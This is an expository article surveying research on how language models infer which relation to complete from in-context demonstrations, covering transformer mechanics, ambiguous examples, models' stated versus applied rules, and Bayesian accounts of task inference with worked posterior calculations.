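# How language models infer from examples which relation to complete

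## What it means to infer a relation from examples

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. The examples usually do not name the task. Take two inputs:

> Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →
>
> Japan → yen, Peru → sol, Kenya →

Both lines list the same countries in the same order and end at "Kenya →", but the correct completion is Nairobi for the first and shilling for the second. "Kenya →" alone doesn't favour either answer. A model trained on a large share of the web has encountered Kenya's capital, currency, continent and languages many times, so only the words after Japan and Peru can determine which one to give.

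*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes both mappings in a set of 91 test tasks that are simple enough that models with about a billion parameters should eventually manage them. Even easy tasks depend on the examples. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) built compact learned substitutes for the examples in a prompt and found that substitutes that had access only to the final input could not distinguish between tasks that share their inputs.

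Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Large language models compute these probabilities with a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it learns grammar and facts about the world because both improve its predictions. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the response is a likely continuation of it.

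In the country prompts, each complete pair, such as "Japan → Tokyo", is a demonstration, and the last input, Kenya, is the query. A relation, such as "capital of" or "currency of", is a rule that links subjects to answers. The latent task is the relation that produced the demonstrations, which the prompt doesn't name. Task selection means settling on one latent task among the several the model could perform.

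The older way to get a pretrained model to name capitals was fine-tuning, which means training it further on data for that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the same weights produce Nairobi after one prompt and shilling after the other. The difference between giving a capital and giving a currency can therefore exist only in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes the prompt.

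### The transformer in brief

Modern large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), then revises it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the changing vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

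Layers come in two types. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and their business is to move information between positions. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to position i the quantity

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The weights A_ij are positive and sum to one over the positions j. They determine where the head reads from, and the head computes them afresh for every prompt by comparing a vector at position i (the "query") with a vector at each position it can read (the "key"). This query is unrelated to the query of a prompt. The matrices W_V and W_O are learned in training and determine what information the head copies and how it writes that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads is entirely separable from what it copies. For example, a head could read from both Tokyo and Lima and copy only the information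 that each is a capital city.

The other type is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the stream at each position separately. Much factual knowledge is probably stored in these layers. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that locates facts there and other work that finds some in attention layers too.

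In the country prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the last arrow. That position starts with little more than the vector for an arrow, much like the positions of the arrows after Japan and Peru. Attention heads must bring it information about Kenya and about the demonstrations, and some layer has to supply Nairobi, which does not appear in the prompt.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how information moves from the examples to the query in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Their prompts pair sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the query sentence with these stored classes and carry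 the matching label to the final position. Attention can copy the answer in this task because the label is already in the prompt, whereas a model asked for a country's capital has to retrieve the name from its weights.

### Finding the relation and recalling the fact

Completing "Kenya →" correctly thus takes two steps, which a one-word answer doesn't show separately. Huang and colleagues distinguish them with the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must first infer that the relation is nationality and then retrieve Curie's. In their formal version, a hidden relation r and three subjects are drawn, and the model is given the pairs (s₁, r(s₁)) and (s₂, r(s₂)) and must complete r(s₃).

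A model uses stored knowledge first to infer the relation from the examples and then to apply it to the query. If the model doesn't know that Lima is Peru's capital, the example "Peru → Lima" helps it less in inferring the relation. Missing knowledge about Kenya, the query, affects only the second step.

A model can fail at inferring the relation or at recalling the answer, independently of each other. Suppose the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals and the query is Kenya. If the model answers "shilling", it has correctly recalled Kenya's currency but completed the wrong relation. If it answers "Mombasa", it seems to have recalled the wrong Kenyan city, but this diagnosis is less certain because Mombasa would also be a correct answer to "main port of". "Kampala" would be a clearer failure of recall because it is a capital, but of Uganda.

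In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in their scoring. Their motivating prompt pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then leaves the Parthenon for the model to complete. The model might equally have stored a year or an architectural style for the Parthenon. Besides exact matches, they count answers of the right type ("Kampala" would qualify) and answers that belong to the right subject ("shilling" would qualify).

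They also showed that a model can store facts and still fail to infer which relation to complete. They trained a small transformer on artificial texts about 256 subjects with eight attributes each, in which the wording before each attribute signalled its type. The model learned to recall the facts when given that wording, but its accuracy was close to zero on bare pairs without it. Fine-tuning on bare pairs for half of the subjects then led to good performance on the other half as well. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those held-out subjects, so the model had learned how to find the relation.

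An experiment by Jhingran supports the same conclusion in an older model pretrained on real text, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. Given ten demonstrations, GPT-2 turned past-tense verbs into the present tense with an accuracy of 0.13. When Jhingran replaced the demonstrations with a learned substitute and kept the model's weights frozen, accuracy rose to 0.85. GPT-2 already had the ability, but the ten demonstrations did not elicit it. Low accuracy on a prompt of examples is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the underlying skill.

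### Learning a task or locating it

The question of what examples do for a model dates from the work on GPT-3, which made in-context learning prominent. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model and tested it on dozens of tasks without updating its weights. They gave it an instruction alone (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), or as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Performance generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and larger models gained more from them.

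That pattern looks like learning, but the GPT-3 team left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. In a footnote, they described their terms as "agnostic" on the question. In discussing the limitations of their work, they treated it as a spectrum on which a model's place may vary from task to task. They thought that unscrambling words, or using a nonsense word after seeing its definition, was likely to be learned on the spot, while translation must come from pretraining.

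Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the main function of the examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". Part of their case is that a handful of French sentences with English versions is too few to teach French. The vocabulary and grammar must therefore already be in the model's weights, and the examples can do little more than indicate that the task is translation.

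If so, a better signal should replace the examples. They tested this with GPT-3 models, using a prompt that gave the word "French", a colon and the sentence to translate, followed by "English" and another colon. With this prompt and no examples, the larger of two models scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. It scored 27.9 with ten examples in the format of the original GPT-3 tests. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score to 27.6, and using ten brought it back to 33.4.

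The dip in performance with one example is hard to reconcile with any account in which each demonstration teaches the model a bit more. Reynolds and McDonell attributed it to contamination, in which the model continued the example as though it were part of a story. They also noticed that in many zero-shot failures, the model had continued with another French sentence or printed blanks for a student to fill in, instead of translating. A model that does this has failed to identify the task, so its score doesn't measure how well it knows French.

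Reynolds and McDonell's evidence does not fully support their conclusion. It covers one language pair, and the smaller model did slightly better with ten examples in the original format (25.1) than with the bare colon prompt (23.5). The GPT-3 team had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, probably on a model of the larger size, and none of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts came near it. Most importantly, the GPT-3 team had already said that translation is learned in pretraining. The results therefore show that examples can work by locating a task the model has already learned, but not that they always work that way. Gao and Gao's foo and bar labels are a counterexample, because no pretraining text could have fixed which label goes with which kind of sentence. The model had to learn that pairing from the prompt, even if it could already tell a pleasant sentence from an unpleasant one.

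Some of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Sewon Min, who has studied which features of demonstrations matter, told The Gradient in *In-Context Learning, In Context* that if learning means gaining an ability the model did not have before, it must involve weight updates. Under that definition, nothing that happens inside a prompt counts as learning, regardless of experimental results.

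### Three senses of "selecting"

"Locating" and "selecting" are metaphors too, and researchers use them for claims of quite different strength.

In the most modest sense, a model has selected "capital of" if its outputs are the answers that relation would give. A single query can rarely establish this. Nairobi is both Kenya's capital and its largest city, so the right answer to the first country prompt fits both relations. Only queries for which the two relations give different answers can distinguish them.

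Good answers also don't show how the model reached them. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 between 100 and 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered, and the researchers had checked that the examples fitted no other rule of the kind under study. The models labelled new cases with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. When asked to state the rule, they never named the right set of attributes and tended to list nearly all the attributes. The rules they stated had an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.63 on the same new cases, where guessing would score 0.50.

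The models may have used the rule without being able to put it into words, but an accuracy of at most 0.83 would also fit a rougher method that often agrees with the rule. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they fine-tuned a smaller model only to state rules. It recovered 96% of them in full, but its labelling of new cases fell to chance. Training on both tasks together brought both to 97% or better. Whether a model states the relation correctly is therefore weak evidence of whether it used that relation to produce its answers.

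A second use of "selecting" concerns probabilities. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) assumes a finite set of latent tasks, each with some probability before the model sees any examples. Demonstrations raise the probability of some tasks and lower that of others, which produces the task posterior, the probability of each latent task given the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' 2021 account, as The Gradient summarises it, the model "selects" a task in the sense that this probability concentrates on one candidate as examples accumulate. Selection is then a matter of degree. After two demonstrations, a model might assign 0.7 to "capital of" and 0.3 to "largest city of", and its next-token probabilities would mix the answers in that proportion. The mixture wouldn't show for Kenya, because Nairobi is both the capital and the largest city. If the query were the United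 States, the probability would be divided between Washington and New York.

The strongest use is a claim about what goes on inside the network: some internal variable encodes the relation, and an experimenter can read it and change it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave this idea a compact form:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the transformer, S the demonstrations and x the query. The function A condenses the demonstrations into a vector without using the query, and f applies that vector to the query without using the demonstrations again. Transformers do not have to work this way, because every layer has access to both the demonstrations and the query. A model could in principle compare Kenya directly with Japan and Peru, much as a nearest-neighbour method would, and might produce the same outputs without ever representing "capital of" in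 general.

An intervention can distinguish these possibilities. If the vector exists, inserting the one from the currency prompt into a run on the capital prompt should make the model complete "Kenya →" with "shilling", even though every example in the prompt still shows a capital. A model that worked by direct comparison would have no such vector to insert.

The probabilistic and internal readings can both be true of the same network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to predict sequences from several random processes, each of which counts as a task. One layer pools information from across the sequence into a single vector, and an analysis found that this vector represents the task posterior. In that network, at least, the variable an experimenter would edit encodes how probable each task is.

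## When the examples fit more than one relation

"France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo" looks like a request for capitals, but Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries. Both relations fit, and nothing else in the prompt favours either. The standard term for the set of candidates that fit the evidence so far is the version space. If H is the set of relations under consideration and D the demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the version space is

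V(D) = { r ∈ H : r(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }

A relation drops out of V(D) if it gives the wrong answer for even one demonstration. When only one relation remains, the demonstrations are identifying. Two descriptions count as the same relation if they give the same answer for every possible input, since no demonstration could distinguish them.

### Which relations remain

| Demonstrations | Relations that fit | An input that separates them |
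|---|---|---|
| France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo | capital; largest city | Turkey: Ankara or Istanbul |
| Mexico → peso, Chile → peso | currency; "always answer peso" | Kenya: shilling or peso |
| Luxembourg → Luxembourg | capital; largest city; copying the input | Turkey: Ankara, Istanbul or Turkey |

Adding "Turkey → Ankara" to the first prompt rules out "largest city", and "Australia → Canberra" would do the same. An added demonstration helps identify the relation only if the remaining candidates give different outputs for its input. Adding "Colombia → peso" and "Argentina → peso" would double the length of the second prompt without ruling out either candidate, whereas adding "Peru → sol" would leave only one.

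Queries can also fit more than one relation. If the query is Colombia, a model that retrieves currencies and a model that always answers "peso" give the same output. A model that named each country's largest city would get full marks on a test of capitals that used only France, Japan and Kenya. To find out which relation the model selected, an experimenter has to ask about a country whose capital is not its largest city, such as Turkey, and preferably about several, because a model that selected capitals could also answer "Istanbul" if it failed to recall Ankara.

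Whether demonstrations identify a single relation depends on which relations H contains. "Turkey → Ankara" rules out "largest city" but not "seat of government", which differs from "capital" in only a few countries, such as the Netherlands (Amsterdam is the capital, but the government sits in The Hague). If H also contains "the capital, except for Kenya, where it is the currency", that relation fits every list of capitals that omits Kenya. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) give a similar example in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* A model that perfectly sorts sentences by whether they contain "lizard" might be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is an invented word. No finite set of demonstrations rules out every rule of this kind, so a model needs to prefer some of the fitting relations over others. Bayesian accounts express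 this preference as a prior probability for each task.

For exact results, researchers restrict H to a family of rules that a computer can list in full. Liu and colleagues did this for their artificial rules, which place conditions on some of seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. For one type of rule, which requires at least a set number of its four conditions to hold, the median number of rival rules that still fitted was 41,537 after five demonstrations, 660 after 12 and 4 after 30. Depending on the type of rule, all remaining candidates agreed on a given query after a median of 7 to 21 demonstrations, but identifying the whole rule took a median of 14 to 52. Similarly, if the remaining candidates are "capital" and "largest city", they agree on Kenya because Nairobi is both.

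A further demonstration can never enlarge the version space, but it can increase uncertainty about which task is meant. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier theory for implying that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, which they say often conflicts with experimental results. They attribute this error to ignoring that some tasks are more probable than others from the start. For instance, a demonstration can make a very probable task unlikely and leave two others equally probable.

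### What models choose when several tasks fit

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested such preferences directly. They gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the sentiment or for the subject. They then tested the models only on texts for which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. For a feature h, their measure was the share of test texts on which the model's label matched h:

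h-accuracy = (number of test texts x with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test texts)

Here f(x) is the model's label. The scores for the two rival features sum to 100%, so 50% means no preference. Each score is an average over three randomly drawn prompts, with 1,200 test texts.

For some pairs of features, both models strongly favored one. When the label could depend on either sentiment or the final punctuation mark, the original GPT-3 model (davinci) labeled 98.3% of the test texts by sentiment, and text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, did so for 99.1%. The models differed on other pairs. When the choice was between sentiment and the subject of the review, davinci used sentiment 56.1% of the time, close to an even split, while text-davinci-002 used it 92.4% of the time. On pairs of sentences where the label could mean either that the first sentence implies the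 second or that the text comes from a particular genre, davinci used genre 88.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 used implication 65.9% of the time. For toxic comments, neither model clearly favored one feature overall.

Si and colleagues also replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with texts that fitted only the less favoured feature, so the favoured one no longer fitted all the demonstrations. For text-davinci-002, this raised the use of the review's subject from 7.6% to 99.3%. But when the new demonstrations pointed to punctuation, the use of punctuation rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%. The model still followed sentiment, even though sentiment now matched the labels of just half the demonstrations, no better than guessing. In the country prompt, this would be like continuing to name largest cities after seeing "Turkey → Ankara".

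So a model may choose a relation that the examples rule out. It is less clear why text-davinci-002 didn't follow the evidence. Si and colleagues suspected that models have trouble recognising features unrelated to meaning. If so, the model may have erred more because it failed to detect the punctuation than because it favoured sentiment.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, studied how quickly models settle on the right task as they see more examples. Each example is a sentence with two features that could determine its label of X or Y. In "The duck is in the canyon", these are whether the subject is an animal and whether the location is outdoors. The researchers built six tasks from three such pairs of features and presented up to 20 examples, revealing the correct label after each. The features varied independently, so the ambiguity should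 disappear quickly. Each example after the first has an even chance of showing which feature determines the label, so the probability that the task is still ambiguous after n examples is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6% after five.

Across 720 prompts per model, text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, who scored about the same as much weaker models. Neither the models nor the participants matched an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples identify the task. The human scores may partly reflect fatigue over 20 examples. People also had preferences. After two examples, which left both features possible, participants always chose correctly when the intended feature was negation, whereas models were at chance.

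Training on ambiguous prompts seems to help a model handle ambiguity in new tasks. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The model caught up with text-davinci-002 when both features varied within the training prompts, but it didn't improve at all when only one feature varied, which made the training prompts unambiguous.

They also tested a more practical case, in which text-davinci-002 had to write commands that create storage on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt contained two demonstrations, and both happened to involve people with Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For a new user called Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another one. It chose another location far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding a demonstration with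 a name of the same origin as the new user's almost removed the problem, but someone who hadn't noticed the ambiguity would have had no reason to add one.

These GPT-3 models are now several generations old. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined the same kind of choice in three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids with each colour replaced by an arbitrary digit, and had to state the rule as well as produce the output.

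In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the digits that occur least often and returning the second smallest. That rule fits all the demonstrations and gives the right answer for the test grid, so checking only the answer would have missed it. With text input and access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the human participants (73%). About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

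The comparison with people is not quite fair because the people worked from pictures, so they could not have ranked colours by their digits. About 19% of the human rules were also missing or too unclear to classify. A model's choice can also vary between runs. In a smaller test with three runs per puzzle, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Even so, the result shows that stronger models still settle on relations their users did not intend, and that an ordinary test may not reveal this.

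### Whether right answers show that the model found the rule

The models in Beger and colleagues' puzzles stated some rule, but a model can also answer correctly without a general rule. Given the prompt "Uganda → shilling, Tanzania → shilling, Japan → yen, Kenya →", a model could correctly answer "shilling" by copying the answer for the most similar country. Asking about Rwanda would expose this shortcut, because Rwanda's currency is the franc. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *MIRAGE* that models tend to work this way on artificial rule-finding tasks. The models rely on examples close to the new case, and can answer it correctly with fewer examples than they need to state the rule.

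More test inputs per task make such shortcuts easier to detect. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and checked by hand that the demonstrations determined the rule. The best open-weight model overall solved 63% of the individual inputs, but every model they tested solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

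That gap could arise because a model found a rule that works only for some inputs, or because it found the right rule but made a mistake in a large grid, where one wrong cell counts as failure. Beger and colleagues observed the second pattern when they presented puzzles as images. In their test, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so the strongest commercial models may score higher.

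Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a direct answer because they scored the stated rule and the predictions separately. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B on 48 rules, 16 of each of three types. Depending on the type, a case was positive if it met all the conditions, at least one of them, or at least a set number of them. One of the 48 sets of 100 demonstrations also fit a single rival rule. The other 47 sets and all the sets of 200 fit no rival, so ambiguity cannot explain the models' failures.

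The models' predictions were more accurate than the rules they stated. On identical queries, the stated rule gave the opposite answer for between 32% and 39% of the predictions that the model had got right. In their rules, the models listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes on average, when at most four mattered. When they did name a relevant attribute, they often allowed too many of its levels, and three of the four models set the required number of conditions too high whenever they got it wrong. If a rule needs only one condition to be met, accepting several levels of nearly every attribute makes it true of almost any case. This probably explains why the stated rules of this type scored 0.50 or 0.51, about the same as guessing.

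Partial hints seldom corrected the models' rules. Telling the models which attributes mattered helped considerably when all conditions had to hold, and 19% to 84% of those rules were then correct, but it did not help with the other two types. Supplying the permitted levels as well raised the figure to between 81% and 100% for rules that required all conditions or any one of them, but that hint contained the entire rule. When Liu and colleagues added one false level to each condition in the hint, correct rules became rarer in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, although the demonstrations contained the evidence needed to reject the false levels.

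A model may be following a rule even if it cannot state it, and Sherburn and colleagues provide good evidence of this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains a given word. They included altered inputs designed to expose a model that had learned a similar but different rule. On ten rules, the model was at least 95% accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs. When asked to put the rule into words, it failed in all 200 attempts. Even when choosing between two descriptions, it beat chance on only about half of the rules. Tamkin and colleagues also found that text-davinci-002 often could not name the feature it had just used successfully.

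Models also vary widely in their ability to state rules. When Sherburn and colleagues gave the examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly described 7% of the three rules it classified best, and GPT-4 described 72% of its own best three. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 stated the intended rule for most of its right answers. Across all the models and settings, the stated rule agreed with the output in over 90% of the cases they checked. Results from four models of 2024 and early 2025 don't justify conclusions about language models in general.

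The objection is weaker for those four models, because their predictions were also imperfect, with an accuracy of 0.83 at best. Identifying demonstrations determine the answer to every query, so a model that applied the exact rule without error would have scored 1.00. Errors in applying the rule could explain some of the shortfall, so Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct rule in plain English. Accuracy rose to between 0.76 and 1.00, and was higher than for prediction from demonstrations in all 12 combinations of model and rule type. When predicting from demonstrations, the models most likely used a rougher method, such as checking a few of the conditions or comparing similar cases. Their modest prediction accuracy is better evidence for this than their failed statements of the rule.

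The prompt may have made the models' stated rules worse. It required a fixed format and included the instruction "Change the rule as little as possible", which is odd when the starting rule is empty. But it also told the models to list only the attributes that matter, so its wording hardly explains why they listed nearly all of them. Letting the models reason first, or criticise and revise their own rule, did not consistently improve the results.

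Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to state rules and to predict labels. They used 3,000 rules of the type that requires a set number of conditions, and for each rule the model practised stating it once and predicting a label twice. After training, it did both almost perfectly on new rules with unfamiliar combinations of attributes, whereas its predictions had an accuracy of only 0.64 before. The skill carried over to the two rule types absent from training, with 94% and 98% of rules correct. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on prediction alone, so it remains unclear whether practice in stating rules contributed to the better predictions. The model trained only to state rules predicted labels at chance level. It could evidently extract the rule from the demonstrations, so it may have lost its tendency to answer with a label.

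Researchers can also look inside a model, which doesn't depend on what it can put into words. Mondorf and colleagues compared the internal representations of their grid puzzles and found that they cluster by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles otherwise look different. A model can thus encode something about the task without describing it. But the clusters alone do not show that a model has found the exact rule, such as "recolour the objects inside the container", because puzzles with different rules share a cluster.

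## Task inference as Bayesian updating

When several relations fit the demonstrations, a model needs some way to weigh them. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning describe the weighing with a mixture formula:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | task, query) · p(task | prompt)

The term p(answer | task, query) is the probability of an answer if the task were known. For the task "capital of" and the query Kenya, it is close to one for Nairobi and close to zero for shilling. The term p(task | prompt) is the task posterior. The formula multiplies the two terms for each task and adds up the products. The prediction is therefore an average of the answer probabilities under each task, weighted by the task posterior, and the model does not have to select a single task.

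Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) · p(y₁ | task, x₁) · … · p(yₙ | task, xₙ)

Here p(task) is the prior, the probability of the task before any demonstrations. Each later factor measures how well the task predicts one demonstration. ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. In this simple form, the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter, and only the answers, not the choice of countries, provide information about the task.

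### A worked posterior

Suppose a model considers three relations, with priors of 0.6 for "capital of", 0.3 for "largest city of" and 0.1 for "currency of". Each relation assigns probability 0.9 to its own answer and 0.01 to any other listed answer. Because wrong answers have nonzero probability, a relation that doesn't match a demonstration becomes improbable but isn't eliminated, as it would be in the version space.

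For "France → Paris", the weights are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for capital, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for largest city and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for currency. Dividing each by their sum, 0.811, gives the posterior.

| Demonstrations | Capital | Largest city | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| France → Paris | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| France → Paris, Turkey → Ankara | 0.994 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
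| France → euro | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.909 |

Paris almost eliminates currency but leaves the odds of capital versus largest city at the prior's 2:1. If the query at this point were Turkey, the formula would give Ankara a probability of about 0.60 and Istanbul about 0.31. Adding "Turkey → Ankara" as a demonstration multiplies the odds of capital versus largest city by 0.9/0.01 = 90, raising them to 180:1. The last row starts again from the prior, and a single demonstration is enough to overturn it.

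Each demonstration adds a fixed amount to the log odds between two relations. Paris adds nothing to the log odds of capital over largest city, and Ankara adds log 90, about 4.5. Ten demonstrations like Ankara would add ten times as much as one, but real models depart from this sum.

### From next-token prediction to a posterior

Developers don't train ordinary language models to apply Bayes' rule, so the Bayesian account must explain why learning to predict the next token would lead models to apply it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives an answer from assumptions about the training text.

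"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" assumes that each training document is generated from a hidden concept. The concept is drawn from a prior and sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each one. The paper's example is a short biography, which typically goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the middle of such a document well, a model has to infer from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is.

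They also assume that the trained model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly, so its predictions can be derived from that distribution without analyzing the neural network. Given a prompt, the distribution over continuations is an average over concepts, which is the mixture formula with "concept" in place of "task".

Prompts are unlike the training text, however. A biography goes on from "German" to an occupation, whereas a prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they rule out the standard theorems on Bayesian convergence, which typically assume independent observations or data from the model's own distribution. Xie and colleagues therefore treat the jumps as a source of error, and the tokens within each example, which do follow the shared concept, as the source of evidence. Their condition for success is that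 the evidence exceeds the error:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

In this inequality, θ* is the concept behind the prompt, θ is any rival concept, and j runs over the tokens of one example. Each KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how much better, on average, θ* predicts that token than θ does. The ε terms bound the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the inequality holds for every rival, θ* is distinguishable. The weight of a rival relative to θ* then shrinks like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is negative. As n goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the one θ* would give.

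For concepts too similar to satisfy the inequality, Xie and colleagues prove the weaker result that the extra error has a bound that falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of each example. Concepts that are hard to tell apart also lead to similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error. For example, a model that confused "capital of" with "seat of government of" would be wrong about only a few countries.

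Example length matters in Xie and colleagues' model because every token of an example is evidence about the concept, including the tokens of the input, whereas only the answers counted in the worked example. A post from the Stanford AI Lab treats the prompt's format as evidence too, and uses this to explain why models still did well with random labels in some experiments.

### What the synthetic experiments showed

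To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens in total) generated from a uniform mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time) on this dataset, then tested the models on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

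They then removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. A transformer trained on documents from only one concept did not improve with more examples in the prompt. Another, trained on random transitions, failed to learn in context even though its training text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the training text needed several coherent concepts for the model to tell apart, not just variety. The transformer trained on all five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones. The theory does not guarantee success in that case, because it assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training text.

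The theory doesn't explain some other results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out training text equally well, but the 16-layer model was more accurate in context (84.7% against 81.2%). An LSTM with fewer parameters than either reached 95.8%. An account based only on the training distribution can't explain differences between models that fit it equally well. In some settings, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the unfamiliar format initially interfered with prediction.

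GINC is also a favourable test, since its documents come from the process the theory assumes, a mixture of hidden Markov models. It is unclear whether web text resembles such a mixture. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) used data like GINC's and found that a Bayesian learning curve, with a fitted prior and per-example efficiency, describes the models' improvement well across model sizes. Jiao and colleagues object to a different premise, that a trained model matches the distribution of language almost perfectly. Theorists are still working out how much data a transformer would need for that, so the premise is hard to verify for any real model.

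### The martingale objection

The order of the demonstrations provides a more direct test. In the worked posterior, "Turkey → Ankara" has the same effect whether it comes before or after "France → Paris", because multiplication doesn't depend on order. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable. Xie and colleagues tested sets of four GINC examples in all 24 orders and found that accuracy varied by 10% to 40% between orderings of the same set.

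Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. For exchangeable data it says that

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the observations so far. A model that has observed 50 coin tosses should give the 51st and the 70th the same probability of heads. If it generates the tosses in between itself, its forecasts will move up on some runs and down on others, but the average must stay where it was, because the model has received no new information from outside.

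The country prompt behaves this way under Bayes' rule. After "France → Paris", the probability that the relation is "capital" is 0.67. Suppose the model writes its own answer for Turkey and treats it as a further demonstration. It writes Ankara with probability 0.60, which raises the probability of "capital" to 0.994, and Istanbul with probability 0.31, which lowers it to 0.02. The other answers leave it near 0.67. The average over all answers, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.67.

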